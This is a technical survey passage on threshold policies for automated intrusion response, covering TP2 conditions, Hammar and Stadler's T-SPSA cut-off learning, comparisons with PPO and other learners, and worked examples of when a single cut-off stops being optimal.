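TP2 stands for "totally positive of order 2". It describes a table of signal probabilities with one row for each state, from best to worst, and one column for each signal, from lowest to highest. The table is TP2 if, for any two rows and any two columns, the top left entry times the bottom right entry is at least as large as the top right entry times the bottom left. With two states, the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a signal during an intrusion divided by its probability without one, then never falls as the signal gets higher, so a higher signal is always at least as strong evidence of an intrusion.

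The proof uses this property to ensure that a defender who was more suspicious before a signal is still more suspicious after it, and that a higher signal never makes him less suspicious. The transitions between states must also be TP2, which they are in this model because an intrusion never ends by itself.

Hammar and Stadler remark that the signals are TP2 if, for example, they are stochastically monotone. Stochastic monotonicity is the condition that, for every level of alerts, reaching that level or a higher one is at least as likely during an intrusion as without one. However, this is a weaker condition than TP2, as a detector with three possible signals shows:

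| Alerts in one step | Probability without an intrusion | Probability during an intrusion | Likelihood ratio | Intrusion probability afterwards, if it was 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Few | 0.20 | 0.45 | 2.25 | 0.69 |
| Many | 0.30 | 0.35 | 1.17 | 0.54 |

These signals are stochastically monotone, because an intrusion raises the probability of at least a few alerts from 0.50 to 0.80 and the probability of many alerts from 0.30 to 0.35. But they are not TP2, because the likelihood ratio rises from 0.40 to 2.25 for a few alerts and then falls to 1.17 for many. A few alerts are therefore stronger evidence of an intrusion than many. This could happen if careful attackers set off only a few alerts while most large bursts came from a faulty program. Signals that are TP2, however, are always stochastically monotone.

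The theorem still holds despite the mistake, because with two hidden states the defender can always order the signals to satisfy TP2. In the example, the order "none, many, few" gives likelihood ratios of 0.40, 1.17 and 2.25. Reordering the signals doesn't change the intrusion probability after each one, because Bayes' rule uses only the probabilities of the signal that arrived. The costs and the best policy also stay the same.

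The same method works for any set of signals when there are two hidden states, because each signal has one likelihood ratio and the signals can be sorted by it. (A signal that occurs only during an intrusion goes last.) This includes the signals in Hammar and Stadler's model, which combine three counts and have no natural order. Hammar and Stadler judge TP2 to be reasonable from alert counts over 21,000 steps of 30 seconds in their test network, but they do not need that evidence with only two hidden states. Because signals can be sorted, the requirement for account resets has no counterpart for the detector. If a detector fired more often on legitimate accounts than on compromised ones, the administrator could treat the absence of an alert as the warning.

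With three or more hidden states, TP2 can fail however the signals are ordered. Suppose that an account can be legitimate, under attack or quietly controlled by the attacker, in order from best to worst, and that the probabilities of an alert in these states are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.3, because attackers make less noise once they have control. If an alert counts as the higher signal, the last two states violate TP2, because an alert is more likely in the better of the two. If silence counts as the higher signal, the first two states violate it for the same reason. Swapping the last two states would make the signals satisfy TP2, but the order of the states also has to suit the costs and the transitions.

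### Recovering a server before a deadline

Hammar applies the theory to a service that runs as several copies on separate machines, called nodes, so that it keeps working if a few fail. Each node is healthy, compromised or crashed. The node's controller can see crashes, so it is uncertain only whether a running node is healthy or compromised, and it uses alerts as evidence.

In each step, the controller recovers the node or waits. Recovery costs 1 and leaves the node healthy unless it crashes. Waiting costs nothing if the node is healthy and η if it is compromised, where η > 1. A crash ends the problem for that node. Hammar shows that the chance of a crash has the same effect as a discount factor. With a crash probability of 0.01 per step, the expected total cost equals that of an endless problem with a discount factor of 0.99.

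The thesis also sets a deadline, the maximum time allowed between recoveries, to end intrusions that never set off an alert. Hammar proves that, for any given attacker strategy, some best response recovers the node exactly when the intrusion probability reaches a cut-off. This cut-off can change from step to step when there is a deadline, but a single fixed cut-off is enough without one.

Without a deadline, a single cut-off is enough for the same reason as with the account, since a recovery also makes earlier events irrelevant. The theorem holds without any condition on the alerts.

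A deadline complicates this because the best decision also depends on the time left. Two nodes with the same intrusion probability may need different decisions if one has a compulsory recovery in the next step and the other has twenty steps to go. If compulsory recoveries take place on fixed dates, a voluntary recovery in the step just before one protects the node for a single step, so it is worthwhile only if η times the intrusion probability is at least 1. With η = 2, the cut-off in that step is 0.5. Earlier in the cycle, a recovery also protects later steps, which can justify it at a lower probability. If a voluntary recovery instead postpones the next compulsory one, acting in the last step only makes an unavoidable recovery happen earlier, so a probability below 0.5 can be enough there too.

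Hammar's algorithm therefore searches for 24 cut-offs when the deadline is 25 steps, but only one when there is no deadline. People can still read a list of 24 numbers, but to adjust it they need to know how the values should change over the cycle.

Hammar also studies when to add nodes to the whole service. The aim is to add as few as possible while keeping the service available for a required share of the time. The rule adds a node when the number of healthy nodes is at or below a cut-off. To meet the availability requirement, the controller may have to choose at random between two such rules with different cut-offs, since one alone may give too little availability and the other more than necessary.

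This result assumes that one more healthy node now raises the expected number at the next step by exactly 1, which is demanding because the extra node might fail. The assumption also conflicts with another condition of the theorem. In a system with at most ten nodes, the expected number at the next step would have to be ten higher with ten healthy nodes than with none. That is possible only if a system with no healthy nodes never gets any, but the theorem requires that every number of healthy nodes can follow every other with positive probability. The result is therefore best read as an approximation for systems where the number of healthy nodes is not close to zero or the maximum.

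### Restarting a system without monitoring it

Hammar finds that recovering nodes at regular intervals can be optimal when the alerts carry little information. If there are no signals, the intrusion probability depends only on the controller's last observation and the time since then. Avrachenkov, Piunovskiy and Zhang (2026) study this situation in *Threshold Structure of Optimal Policies in Restart POMDPs*. They mention machine maintenance, health care and web crawling as applications, not security, but the model also fits a server that an administrator reinstalls from time to time without monitoring.

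At each step, the controller either lets the hidden state evolve or restarts the system. A restart draws a new state from a fixed distribution and reveals it. Each step adds a penalty for the current state and a penalty for the action. Unlike the other three models, this one allows infinitely many states.

The main condition is that, from every state, the expected cost of the next state if the controller waits is at least the cost of the current state. This holds, for example, if the system can only deteriorate until someone restarts it. Then some optimal policy restarts the system once the time since the last restart reaches a cut-off, which depends on the state that the last restart revealed. The cut-off can be infinite for some states, in which case the controller never restarts the system again.

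The proof first shows that the expected cost of continuing never falls as the time since the last restart grows, because the system does not improve in the meantime. It then shows that the long-run cost of a restart after the current step is the same at any time. So once restarting becomes the better choice, it stays better.

Avrachenkov and colleagues add a result for states ordered from better to worse, where some pairs may not be comparable. If worse states cost at least as much as better ones and tend to lead to worse states, the cut-off for a worse state is never later than the cut-off for a better one.

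Suppose, for example, that a reinstalled server is equally likely to be well or badly configured, and the administrator sees which. An attacker takes over a well-configured server with probability 0.05 per step and a badly configured one with probability 0.10, then stays until the next reinstallation. Each compromised step costs 1 and each reinstallation costs 2. The administrator achieves the lowest average cost, about 0.45 per step, by reinstalling a well-configured server after 11 steps and a badly configured one after 5.

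This policy has two cut-offs on time, but a single cut-off on expected loss is enough to describe it. When reinstallation is due, waiting one more step would bring an expected loss of 0.46 for the well-configured server and 0.47 for the other, just above the average cost of 0.45. One step earlier, the figures are 0.43 and 0.41. An inequality in the paper's proofs shows that this works for the model in general, as long as the cut-offs on time are finite. The controller can therefore replace a rule based on time and the last observed state with one cut-off on the next step's expected loss, which is the same for every starting state.

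Avrachenkov and colleagues need two more conditions to extend the threshold result to long-run average costs. First, the expected cost of an unattended system must approach the same level from every starting state, at a geometric rate. Second, the total saving from a restart must be greater than its extra cost, or it might be best never to restart. In the example, a reinstalled server stays clean for 15 steps on average (20 if it is well configured and 10 if not), so a reinstallation is worthwhile only if it costs less than 15. If future costs are heavily discounted, even a reinstallation that costs less than 15 might not be worthwhile.

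The account in the opening section does not meet the condition that waiting never improves matters, even if its detector is removed. An attacker loses a compromised account with probability 0.2 per step, so the expected loss from an account known to be compromised falls over time. Suppose the administrator learns that the attacker has survived a reset. If nobody intervenes, trust in the account rises from 0 to 0.20, then to 0.35 and 0.46, and eventually approaches 0.80. If another reset is worthwhile at all, it is worthwhile immediately, and it may not be after a long wait. A rule that waits a set time before resetting the account would therefore act too late, but a cut-off on the trust score would still give the right decision.

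## What is gained by learning only the cut-off?

A learner that searches only for a cut-off has far fewer rules to compare, so it needs less simulated experience to find a good one. If the theorems in the previous section apply, the best cut-off does as well as any other rule. Experiments between 2021 and 2024 broadly support this argument, but learners without the restriction often came close to the same results, and the restriction mostly reduced computing time.

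### Fewer rules to tell apart

Suppose an administrator rounds trust scores to 100 possible values. An unrestricted rule chooses between a reset and no action at each value, so there are 2^100 such rules, or about 10^30. Only 101 of them are threshold policies.

A simple way to learn is to try every rule on the same set of simulated episodes (runs of attack and defence) and keep the one with the lowest average cost. Luck can make a bad rule look good, and this is more likely when there are more rules. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives a number of episodes sufficient to estimate every rule's cost to within a chosen error with 95 per cent confidence. This number is proportional to ln(40N) for N rules, which is 8.3 for the threshold policies and 73 for all rules. Learning from all rules therefore needs about nine times as many episodes as learning from only the threshold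 policies for the same guarantee.

The gap is wider if the learner works from a record of which of the last ten steps had an alert, instead of the trust score. There are 1,024 possible records, so there are 2^1024 possible rules, and the same guarantee requires about 86 times as many episodes as learning a cut-off. Using the trust score accounts for a factor of nearly ten in that difference, and learning only the cut-off accounts for the remaining factor of nine.

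Computing the trust score with Bayes' rule requires the probabilities of alerts and takeovers. *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (2026), a study of the technology that runs industrial equipment, avoids this requirement by training a neural network directly on the k latest observations from the intrusion detection system. A larger k gives the network more information but makes learning harder.

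Counting the possible rules overstates the advantage of a cut-off over a neural network. What a network learns at a score of 0.40 usually changes its decision at 0.41 too, so it doesn't learn the action for each score separately.

### How T-SPSA finds a cut-off

Hammar and Stadler developed T-SPSA to learn one cut-off on the intrusion probability for each defensive action. It applies simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), a general method for improving several numbers at once from noisy measurements, in five steps:

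1. Choose a random starting value for each cut-off.
2. For each cut-off, toss a coin to decide whether to move it up or down by a small amount. Make a second set of cut-offs by moving each one the opposite way.
3. Simulate one episode with each set and record the two total rewards.
4. Divide the difference between the rewards by the distance between the two values of each cut-off. The result estimates how fast the reward rises or falls as that cut-off increases.
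5. Shift each cut-off in the direction that seems to raise the reward, and return to step 2 with slightly smaller moves.

A single pair of episodes can be misleading, because if the better set had a higher first cut-off and a lower second one, the algorithm treats both changes as improvements even if only one of them helped. These errors cancel out over many iterations because the coin tosses are independent. Each iteration needs only two episodes for any number of cut-offs, whereas testing three cut-offs one at a time would take six.

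During training, the simulated defender follows a smoothed version of the rule. It acts with probability r^20 / (1 + r^20), where r is the current odds of an intrusion divided by the odds at the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.75, this probability is 0.007 when the intrusion probability is 0.70, 0.5 at 0.75, and 0.997 at 0.80. The smoothed rule is close to a strict cut-off, but the expected reward changes gradually as the cut-off moves, so the algorithm can use the slope to adjust the cut-off.

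Under standard conditions, T-SPSA converges to a local maximum, a set of cut-offs that no small change can improve. The theorems guarantee that an optimal set exists, but not that the reward rises steadily towards it from every starting point. In the account example, the trust score never falls below 0.03, however many alerts arrive in a row. With any strict cut-off below 0.03, the administrator therefore never resets the account, so a search that starts at 0.02 and tries only small moves finds no difference in expected cost. Smoothing creates a slope there, but it is too small to distinguish from the noise of two episodes. Hammar and Stadler therefore run the algorithm several times from different starting points.

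### The 2022 experiment

Hammar and Stadler tested T-SPSA on an emulated company network with 31 components, including web servers, databases and a gateway. They used about a week of recorded alerts and login attempts (21,000 time steps) to build a much faster simulator, where the learning took place.

The researchers trained separate policies against three attackers. The novice scans ports noisily and guesses passwords by brute force, and one defensive action is enough to stop the attack. The experienced attacker uses a quieter scan and adds software exploits, so stopping the attack takes two actions. The expert relies entirely on exploits that need no brute force, and stopping the attack takes all three actions. For the two more skilled attackers, the counts of alerts and logins mostly overlapped with those from normal operation.

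Hammar and Stadler trained policies with five random seeds, for 10,000 episodes each. They evaluated the policies on 500 simulated episodes but only 5 emulated ones. Emulated episodes are slow because the intrusion starts after an average of 100 steps, or 50 minutes.

The learned policies prevented nearly all intrusions and seldom used up their actions before one had started. Their rewards were close to those of an ideal defender who knows exactly when the intrusion begins. They did much better than both a rule that acts on every alert and Snort, a widely used intrusion detection system, when it blocked traffic on its own recommendations. They did slightly worse in the emulation than in the simulator, and they acted too early more often against the two skilled attackers.

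Five emulated episodes are weak evidence. If a policy stops the attacker in all five, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Pooling the five training runs gives 25 episodes and lowers this limit to 11 per cent.

Hammar and Stadler also compared T-SPSA with three other algorithms, but only in the simulator. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a general reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a neural network in small steps, without assuming a cut-off. Both PPO and T-SPSA came close to the optimum within an hour, but T-SPSA was significantly faster, which Hammar and Stadler attribute to its smaller space of policies. The second algorithm, a form of dynamic programming, did not converge in the time allowed.

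The third was Shiryaev's rule with a fixed cut-off of 0.75, which earned less than T-SPSA. Hammar and Stadler attribute T-SPSA's advantage to its use of several cut-offs instead of one. That can't explain any advantage against the novice, because a single action stops the novice and both rules therefore have only one cut-off. Any difference there would have to come from the cut-off's value.

Even with this speed advantage, learning on a live network is impractical. At 30 seconds per step, 10,000 episodes of roughly 100 steps each would take nearly a year. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) describes a similar obstacle for general learners, which often need millions of interactions, each with a cost to the organisation. A live defender also can't calculate the reward, because it depends on whether an intrusion is really under way. T-SPSA therefore needs less simulated experience than PPO, but both still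 need the week of measurements on which the simulator is based.

### A free learner that found a threshold

The year before, in *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping*, Hammar and Stadler had trained an unrestricted neural network with PPO and then examined what it had learned. The defender had one action, blocking the gateway, and faced either a noisy or a stealthy attacker. They built the simulator from measurements over 11,000 time steps. They trained for about 400 rounds of 4,000 simulated steps and repeated the training with three random seeds.

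The network's inputs were the running totals of severe alerts, warnings and login attempts, and the elapsed time, but not the intrusion probability. Even so, it learned a soft threshold and blocked the gateway with high probability once the total number of alerts passed about 130. Severe alerts influenced its decisions the most and login attempts the least.

This is useful evidence because nobody had built a cut-off into the neural network. But a running total of alerts is a poor substitute for a belief over long periods, since false alarms alone will eventually push it past any fixed number. In this study, the intrusion started after only five steps on average, so false alarms had little time to accumulate. In a computer network that is usually quiet for months, the same rule would sooner or later block the gateway unless the neural network learned to correct for elapsed time.

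### More cut-offs, slower learning

*Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control* (2024) offers a more detailed comparison. It covers the server recovery problem from the previous section. Four of the methods search only for cut-offs:

- The cross-entropy method samples many sets of cut-offs, keeps the best ones and samples new sets near them.
- Differential evolution combines good sets to produce new candidates.
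- Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model of the cost and uses it to choose what to try next.
- SPSA works as described above.

The comparison also includes PPO and incremental pruning, a dynamic programming method. The table shows the average computing time and the average cost per step over 20 random seeds:

| Method | Deadline of 5 steps (4 cut-offs) | Deadline of 25 steps (24 cut-offs) | No deadline (1 cut-off) |
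|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy method | 1 min, 0.12 | 14 min, 0.19 | 12 min, 0.16 |
| Differential evolution | 2 min, 0.12 | 15 min, 0.18 | 23 min, 0.16 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 29 min, 0.12 | 90 min, 0.18 | 9 min, 0.15 |
| SPSA | 11 min, 0.18 | 124 min, 0.77 | 4 min, 0.20 |
| PPO | 28 min, 0.18 | 30 min, 0.21 | 29 min, 0.21 |
| Incremental pruning | 11 min, 0.12 | 744 min, 0.18 | over 10,000 min, not converged |

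With a deadline of 5 steps, the best cut-off learners were about 12 to 27 times faster than PPO, and their cost was one third lower. With a deadline of 25 steps, they were only twice as fast, because they had to find 24 numbers while PPO's computing time hardly changed. The difference in cost was also smaller. Differential evolution reached 0.18 ± 0.02 and PPO 0.21 ± 0.07, so the confidence intervals overlap.

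With 24 cut-offs, SPSA, the method behind T-SPSA, failed to converge and did far worse than PPO. The paper's explanation is that SPSA's settings were probably badly chosen. Even so, a restricted policy class doesn't guarantee fast learning, and a poor search method can do worse than a general learner. Hammar repeats the comparison in his thesis, and SPSA again fails to converge.

### Adapting one number to a new attacker

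A single cut-off is also easy to adjust when conditions change. In 2023, Ge and colleagues used this for meta-learning, learning a starting point that adapts quickly to new tasks. Each of their tasks is a version of the account problem with a different attacker or a more vulnerable system. The algorithm looks for a starting cut-off that performs well on a task after one adjustment to it.

In each round, the algorithm draws ten scenarios from a pool of 1,000. For each scenario, it uses SPSA to estimate the slope of the cost at the current cut-off, shifts the cut-off by 0.005 times that slope in the direction that lowers the cost, and estimates the slope again there. It then uses the average of these second slopes to change the shared starting point. An exact calculation would also consider how the starting point affects the size of the adjustment, but Ge and colleagues leave this out to save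 computation.

They compared the adapted cut-off with a fixed one chosen for the average scenario. The table shows the mean cost and standard deviation over 50 runs:

| What varies between scenarios | Average value | Adapted cut-off | Fixed cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover probability | 0.05 | 18.98 ± 1.01 | 19.07 ± 1.45 |
| | 0.15 | 22.69 ± 1.50 | 23.63 ± 1.68 |
| | 0.35 | 29.10 ± 1.54 | 29.45 ± 1.77 |
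| | 0.55 | 30.63 ± 1.70 | 31.51 ± 1.90 |
| | 0.65 | 31.25 ± 1.23 | 32.01 ± 1.41 |
| Probability that an attacker keeps the account | 0.65 | 25.46 ± 0.41 | 26.01 ± 0.59 |
| | 0.70 | 27.89 ± 0.54 | 28.40 ± 0.77 |
| | 0.80 | 29.08 ± 0.53 | 31.10 ± 0.55 |
| | 0.90 | 32.98 ± 0.79 | 33.52 ± 1.03 |
| | 0.95 | 34.15 ± 0.74 | 34.23 ± 0.57 |

The adapted cut-off has the lower mean in every row, but the spreads overlap in nine of the ten. The differences could still be real, because an average over 50 runs is about seven times as precise as a single run. If the runs were independent, seven of the ten differences would exceed two standard errors. But most of the gains are small. Adaptation saves 6.5 per cent in the clearest case and at most 4 per cent in the others.

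Adapting the cut-off should save almost nothing when the average takeover probability is 0.65. By the calculation in the previous section, the best policy when the probability is above about 0.56 is to reset the account at every score, so the same fixed rule suits nearly all these scenarios. The reported saving of 0.76 may mean that the fixed cut-off was not quite the best one.

Ge and colleagues also trained a robust version that gives more weight to the scenarios with the highest costs. They tested it on a distribution of attacker stealthiness estimated from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques and the groups that use them. On this distribution, the robust policy's cost was 32.11, which is 15 per cent higher than the ordinary adapted policy's 27.89. In the worst case, its cost was 32.48, which is 4 per cent lower than the ordinary policy's 33.75. If an organisation weighs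 these two cases by their probability, the robust policy has the lower expected cost only when the organisation considers the worst case more than 77 per cent likely.

All the policies in this experiment are threshold policies, so the experiment can't show whether a cut-off is faster to learn than a neural network. Adjusting to a new scenario also relies on simulation, so the defender needs a usable model of the new attacker before adapting to him.

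### Cut-offs that depend on context

One cut-off for all situations may be too rigid, as in the server recovery problem with a deadline. In *DeepTOP*, Nakhleh and Hou (2022) train a neural network to calculate the cut-off from the context. The policy then compares a single number with that cut-off. In their example of charging an electric car, the number is the current electricity price, and the cut-off is the highest price worth paying, given how much charge the car still needs and how soon it will leave.

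Learning the cut-off is efficient because a small change in it affects decisions only in states right at the cut-off, so the algorithm doesn't need to work out the effect on decisions elsewhere. Nakhleh and Hou prove that the slope of the long-run reward with respect to the cut-off depends only on how much better one action is than the other in states at the cut-off, and how often the system visits them.

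In simulations of car charging, warehouse orders and factory production, DeepTOP learned much faster than two general algorithms, DDPG and TD3, on average over 20 runs. On the charging problem, it matched the known optimal policy after about 2,000 steps. However, DDPG and TD3 are designed for actions on a continuous scale, so they may be weak baselines when there are only two actions. DeepTOP also outperformed SALMUT, another algorithm that learns cut-offs, on the production problem, the only one of the three where SALMUT could be applied.

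None of these tests involved security, and DeepTOP assumes that the system's state is fully visible. To use it for accounts, a defender would first have to calculate the trust score and then treat it as the visible state. The network could learn the cut-off as a single function of the time to the deadline, instead of 24 separate values. But people would again have to understand a neural network, though only one that sets the cut-off.

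Nakhleh and Hou extend the method to problems where a decision maker can act on only a few of many items at once, such as 3 out of 10. A security team that can investigate only three accounts a day faces a similar choice. For each item, the network learns the largest penalty for acting at which acting is still worthwhile, and the policy picks the items with the largest penalties. This avoids searching through every combination of items.

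### The case for learning without a cut-off

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 assumes no threshold. One reason is that the probabilities behind a trust score are hard to obtain. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Model-Free Zero Trust Defense Method Based on Recurrent Actor-Critic Framework* that existing methods are limited in where they can be used because they mostly calculate trust by Bayes' rule from a known model. They train a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one observation to the next, to assess trust without a model of how alerts or takeovers arise. They report excellent results in a simulation that combined security datasets with real-world data.

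Another reason is that many defenders must decide what to do and where, as well as when. In *Zero Trust-Enabled Adaptive Incident Response Using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Godin and colleagues (2026) simulated networks of 15 to 1,010 computers. Their defender has two levels, both trained with PPO. The upper level chooses a part of the network, and the lower level chooses an action there, such as asking users to log in again, withdrawing their access or isolating a computer. Hammar and Stadler's defender cannot make such choices because its three actions come in a fixed order.

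In the smallest computer network, a single neural network trained with PPO was not significantly better at stopping attacks than a simple fixed rule. Splitting the decision into two levels significantly reduced successful attacks but more than doubled the disruption, because the defender often cut computers off entirely. When Lee and colleagues added milder actions, such as withdrawing access, disruption fell from 180 to 50. The defender blocked or diverted 92 per cent of attackers' actions, compared with 74 to 78 per cent for the other methods. It also remained the most effective when the attacker moved through the network in ways the defender had not encountered in training.

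These results come from simulations. Lee and colleagues set the disruption costs themselves and had security practitioners review them. Their comparison does not include a cut-off on a belief, so it can't show whether one would have done worse. It does suggest that an unrestricted network can perform poorly even with 15 computers, and that some built-in structure helps, in this case dividing the decision into levels.

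A learner can also reduce the experience it needs without restricting its policy. *CyberWorld* (2026) trains a defender with a world model, a learned model of how the network responds. In experiments on a network of 15 computers, PPO needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as many steps as this method to match a simple control strategy. A sufficiently accurate world model might also help a cut-off learner by serving as the simulator that T-SPSA needs.

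The choice of rewards can matter as much as the policy class. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) compares detailed rewards, which combine many penalties and incentives, with sparse ones. Sparse rewards made training more reliable and led to less risky policies, if they matched the defender's goal and the learner encountered them often enough. A badly chosen reward would also mislead a cut-off learner, but the resulting error would be simpler, because the defender would act either too early or too late.

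*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) argues that the main difficulty in this field is formulating the defence problem, not choosing a learning algorithm. On that view, part of T-SPSA's success comes from reducing the problem to a few well-timed actions. For larger problems, Hammar and Stadler proposed learning two separate policies, one that decides when to act and another that chooses the action. The first could still be a cut-off, while a more flexible learner handles the second.

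## When does the optimal rule stop being a single cut-off?

A single cut-off can stop being optimal even if the administrator computes every probability correctly and the attacker never reacts to the defence. In the account model, the best rule is to reset the account when its trust score is below a fixed value, but any of the following changes can make another rule better.

### Resets that protect but do not evict

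Suppose an attacker who takes over an account always adds a second way in, so a password reset does not lock him out. A reset still helps a legitimate account, because the old password may be in a leaked database. It cuts the probability that a legitimate account is taken over from 0.20 to 0.05, and it adds 1 to the cost of the current step whether or not the account is compromised. A compromised account costs 15 per step and stays compromised whatever the administrator does.

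With two decisions left, a reset at the last one comes too late to help. At the earlier one, a reset lowers the probability of compromise at the last step by 0.15x, where x is the trust score. After discounting, this saves 0.86 × 15 × 0.15x, or 1.935x, which exceeds the cost of 1 when x is above 0.52. The administrator should therefore reset only the accounts that are probably legitimate.

*Collapsing Bandits and Their Application to Public Health Interventions* (2020) describes the same reversal in health care, where a planner learns a patient's condition only by intervening. It distinguishes forward threshold policies, which intervene when the belief is low, from reverse threshold policies, which intervene when it is high. Its condition for a reverse policy to be optimal requires the intervention to have little effect on patients in the bad state.

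The optimal rule here still has a single cut-off, but it resets accounts above the cut-off, so a learner that can only reset below will not find it. If the learner resets every account, it gains 0.74 at a trust score of 0.9 and loses 0.61 at 0.2. Letting the learner reset in either direction fixes this. With 100 possible trust scores, that raises the number of rules from 101 to 200, and by the Hoeffding calculation in the previous section, the learner needs only about 8 per cent more episodes.

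### Two kinds of attacker

A compromised account may hold an attacker whom a reset would evict, or an entrenched one who would survive it. Suppose a reset has these net values compared with doing nothing:

| State of the account | Net value of a reset |
|---|---|
| Legitimate | −3 |
| Evictable attacker | +5 |
| Entrenched attacker | −4 |

A reset might do harm in the last case because it wipes evidence that investigators need.

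Suppose two accounts each have a trust score of 0.5. In one, any attacker is certainly evictable, so a reset is worth 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 3 = +1. In the other, any attacker is certainly entrenched, so a reset is worth −0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 3 = −3.5. Only the first account should be reset, so trust is no longer a sufficient statistic. If the two cases are equally common, the best rule based on trust alone never resets at this score, which loses an average of 0.5 per account compared with resetting only the evictable cases.

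The full belief now consists of two numbers, the probability e of an evictable attacker and the probability n of an entrenched one. The net value of a reset is 5e − 4n − 3(1 − e − n), which simplifies to 8e − n − 3, so a reset is worthwhile when 8e − n is above 3. If we draw all possible beliefs as a triangle with one corner for each state, the boundary 8e − n = 3 is a straight line.

In this example, a single cut-off works well if the administrator applies it to a different score, e. The line crosses the triangle between e = 0.375, where there is no entrenched attacker, and e = 0.444, where the account is certainly compromised. Resetting whenever e is above 0.412 is therefore wrong only in a narrow band, and never loses more than 0.3 per decision. It would be a mistake to add the two kinds of attacker together before applying a cut-off.

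When decisions repeat, the boundary can be a curve. Krishnamurthy (2010), in *Quickest Detection with Social Learning*, gives conditions under which a single curve separates stopping from continuing in a change-detection problem with several hidden states. He also shows how to search for the best straight-line approximation by simulation, using SPSA. With three states, the line has two parameters, and he derives limits on its slope that keep the rule consistent with the likelihood ratio order. In all four of his numerical examples with three states, the best policy had a single boundary, which was exactly straight in two of them.

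Threshold results for more than two states need stronger assumptions than the two-state theorems. *Whittle Index Policy for Three State Collapsing Bandits* (Meshram, Krishna and Kaza, 2026) studies a three-state model in which acting reveals the state. Its conditions for a threshold-type policy include a limit on how sharply the best achievable value can change as the belief changes. For an account with several kinds of attacker, a learner could first search for a straight-line boundary, then check by simulation whether a more flexible one does better.

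### Investigating before acting

A third action can require several cut-offs even with two hidden states. Suppose the administrator can investigate an account as well as reset it or leave it alone. An investigation is most useful when the answer is uncertain, so it tends to be best in the middle of the scale, between leaving the account alone and resetting it. But Ross (1971), in *Quality Control under Markovian Deterioration*, showed that the best policy doesn't always divide the scale into these three regions.

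Ross's model concerns a machine that is either good or bad. In the numerical example in Ross's technical report of 1968, a good machine goes bad with probability 0.1 per period and then stays bad until the operator overhauls it. In each period, the operator has three options:

- Produce without inspection, which costs 4 if the machine is bad and nothing if it is good.
- Produce and inspect the item, which costs 6 and reveals the state of the machine.
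- Overhaul the machine, which costs 10, stops production for the period and makes the machine good.

With eight periods left and almost no discounting, the best action depends on the probability that the machine is bad:

| Probability that the machine is bad | Best action |
|---|---|
| Below 0.404 | Produce |
| 0.404 to 0.489 | Inspect |
| 0.489 to 0.521 | Produce |
| Above 0.521 | Overhaul |

The second "produce" region exists because producing there only postpones an overhaul by one period. At a probability of 0.5, producing one more item raises the probability to 0.55, and the operator overhauls the machine in the next period. Waiting avoids an inspection that would often lead to an overhaul anyway, and the expected cost of the delay is only 2.

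Ross proves that this two-state model needs at most four regions. According to Ross, Girshick and Rubin wrongly claimed in 1952 that three were enough for a related model, in which an inspection may not reveal the true state, and Taylor published the first counterexample in 1965. For a machine with more than two states, *Markovian Deterioration with Uncertain Information* (1976) gives the same limit of four if the machine can only deteriorate and its transitions are TP2. Mine and Kawai (1982) credit Rosenfield with a similar four-region result for inspection and replacement.

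An optimal rule can have four regions even when they make little difference to the cost. In Ross's example, choosing the better of producing and overhauling in the "inspect" region, instead of inspecting, adds at most 0.21 to a total cost of about 19. Not producing in the second "produce" region adds at most 0.07. Both figures assume that the operator makes the best decisions afterwards.

The example also depends on the deadline. If the machine runs forever with the same costs and the operator minimises the average cost per period, inspection is never worthwhile, and the optimal rule is to overhaul the machine once the probability that it is bad reaches a single cut-off of about 0.60. If an inspection costs 5.5 instead of 6, the optimal rule has four regions again, but the second "produce" region covers only probabilities from 0.586 to 0.593. After the first inspection or overhaul, the probability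 never falls in that range, so the region no longer affects any decision.

When an inspection costs 5.5, the best policy costs 2.37 per period on average, and the best rule without inspections costs 2.39, less than 1 per cent more. When an inspection costs 4.1, the best policy costs 2.17, and the best rule without inspections costs about 10 per cent more. A single cut-off between production and overhaul is therefore a good approximation only when inspections are expensive. Waldmann (1982), in *On two-state quality control under Markovian deterioration*, derives upper and lower bounds on the lowest cost in Ross's model and uses them to construct nearly optimal rules that are easy to apply. With such bounds, an operator can check how close a simple rule is to optimal without finding the optimal rule.

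### A limit on false resets

An organisation may limit how many legitimate users it disturbs instead of assigning a penalty to each false reset. Suppose it has many accounts with the trust score of 0.90 from the opening example. In the next step, 20 out of 100 set off an alert and fall to 0.44, while the rest rise to 0.98. Resetting every account with an alert would produce 8.75 false resets per 100 accounts, and resetting none would produce zero.

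If the limit is 5 per 100, no single cut-off reaches it exactly. A cut-off above 0.44 exceeds the limit, and a cut-off below 0.44 resets nobody. The administrator can reach exactly 5 by resetting each account that set off an alert with probability 0.57. This is the same as choosing at random between a cut-off above 0.44 and one below it.

Such a mixture is optimal because the limit acts like an extra penalty for each false reset. At a score of 0.4375, a reset has an immediate net value of 1.5. An extra penalty of 3.43 per false reset would cancel that value and make the two cut-offs equally good. The administrator can then mix them in whatever proportion meets the limit.

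Without randomisation, the organisation could reset nobody and would lose a saving of about 17 per 100 accounts. The loss is smaller if the scores are spread out, because the administrator can then place a cut-off that uses nearly all the allowance. Randomisation is awkward to explain, since two users with identical records may get different treatment.

The rule for adding servers in *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control* has the same form, because the service must meet an availability target on average. The paper's algorithm for computing this rule treats the number of healthy servers as known and solves a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear costs and constraints. The program finds the best policy whether or not it is a mixture of cut-offs, so the algorithm does not need the threshold theorem. The authors solved it within two minutes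 for systems with up to 2,048 servers.

### Analysts who can handle only a few accounts

The cut-off has to change with the workload when resets need an analyst's time. Suppose the time needed for one reset is worth m elsewhere. Based on immediate costs alone, a reset has a net value of 5 − 8x − m, so the cut-off is (5 − m)/8. It is 0.625 when the analyst is idle, 0.5 when m = 1 and 0.25 when m = 3. A fixed cut-off would either leave the analyst underused on quiet days or produce more resets than the analyst could handle on busy ones.

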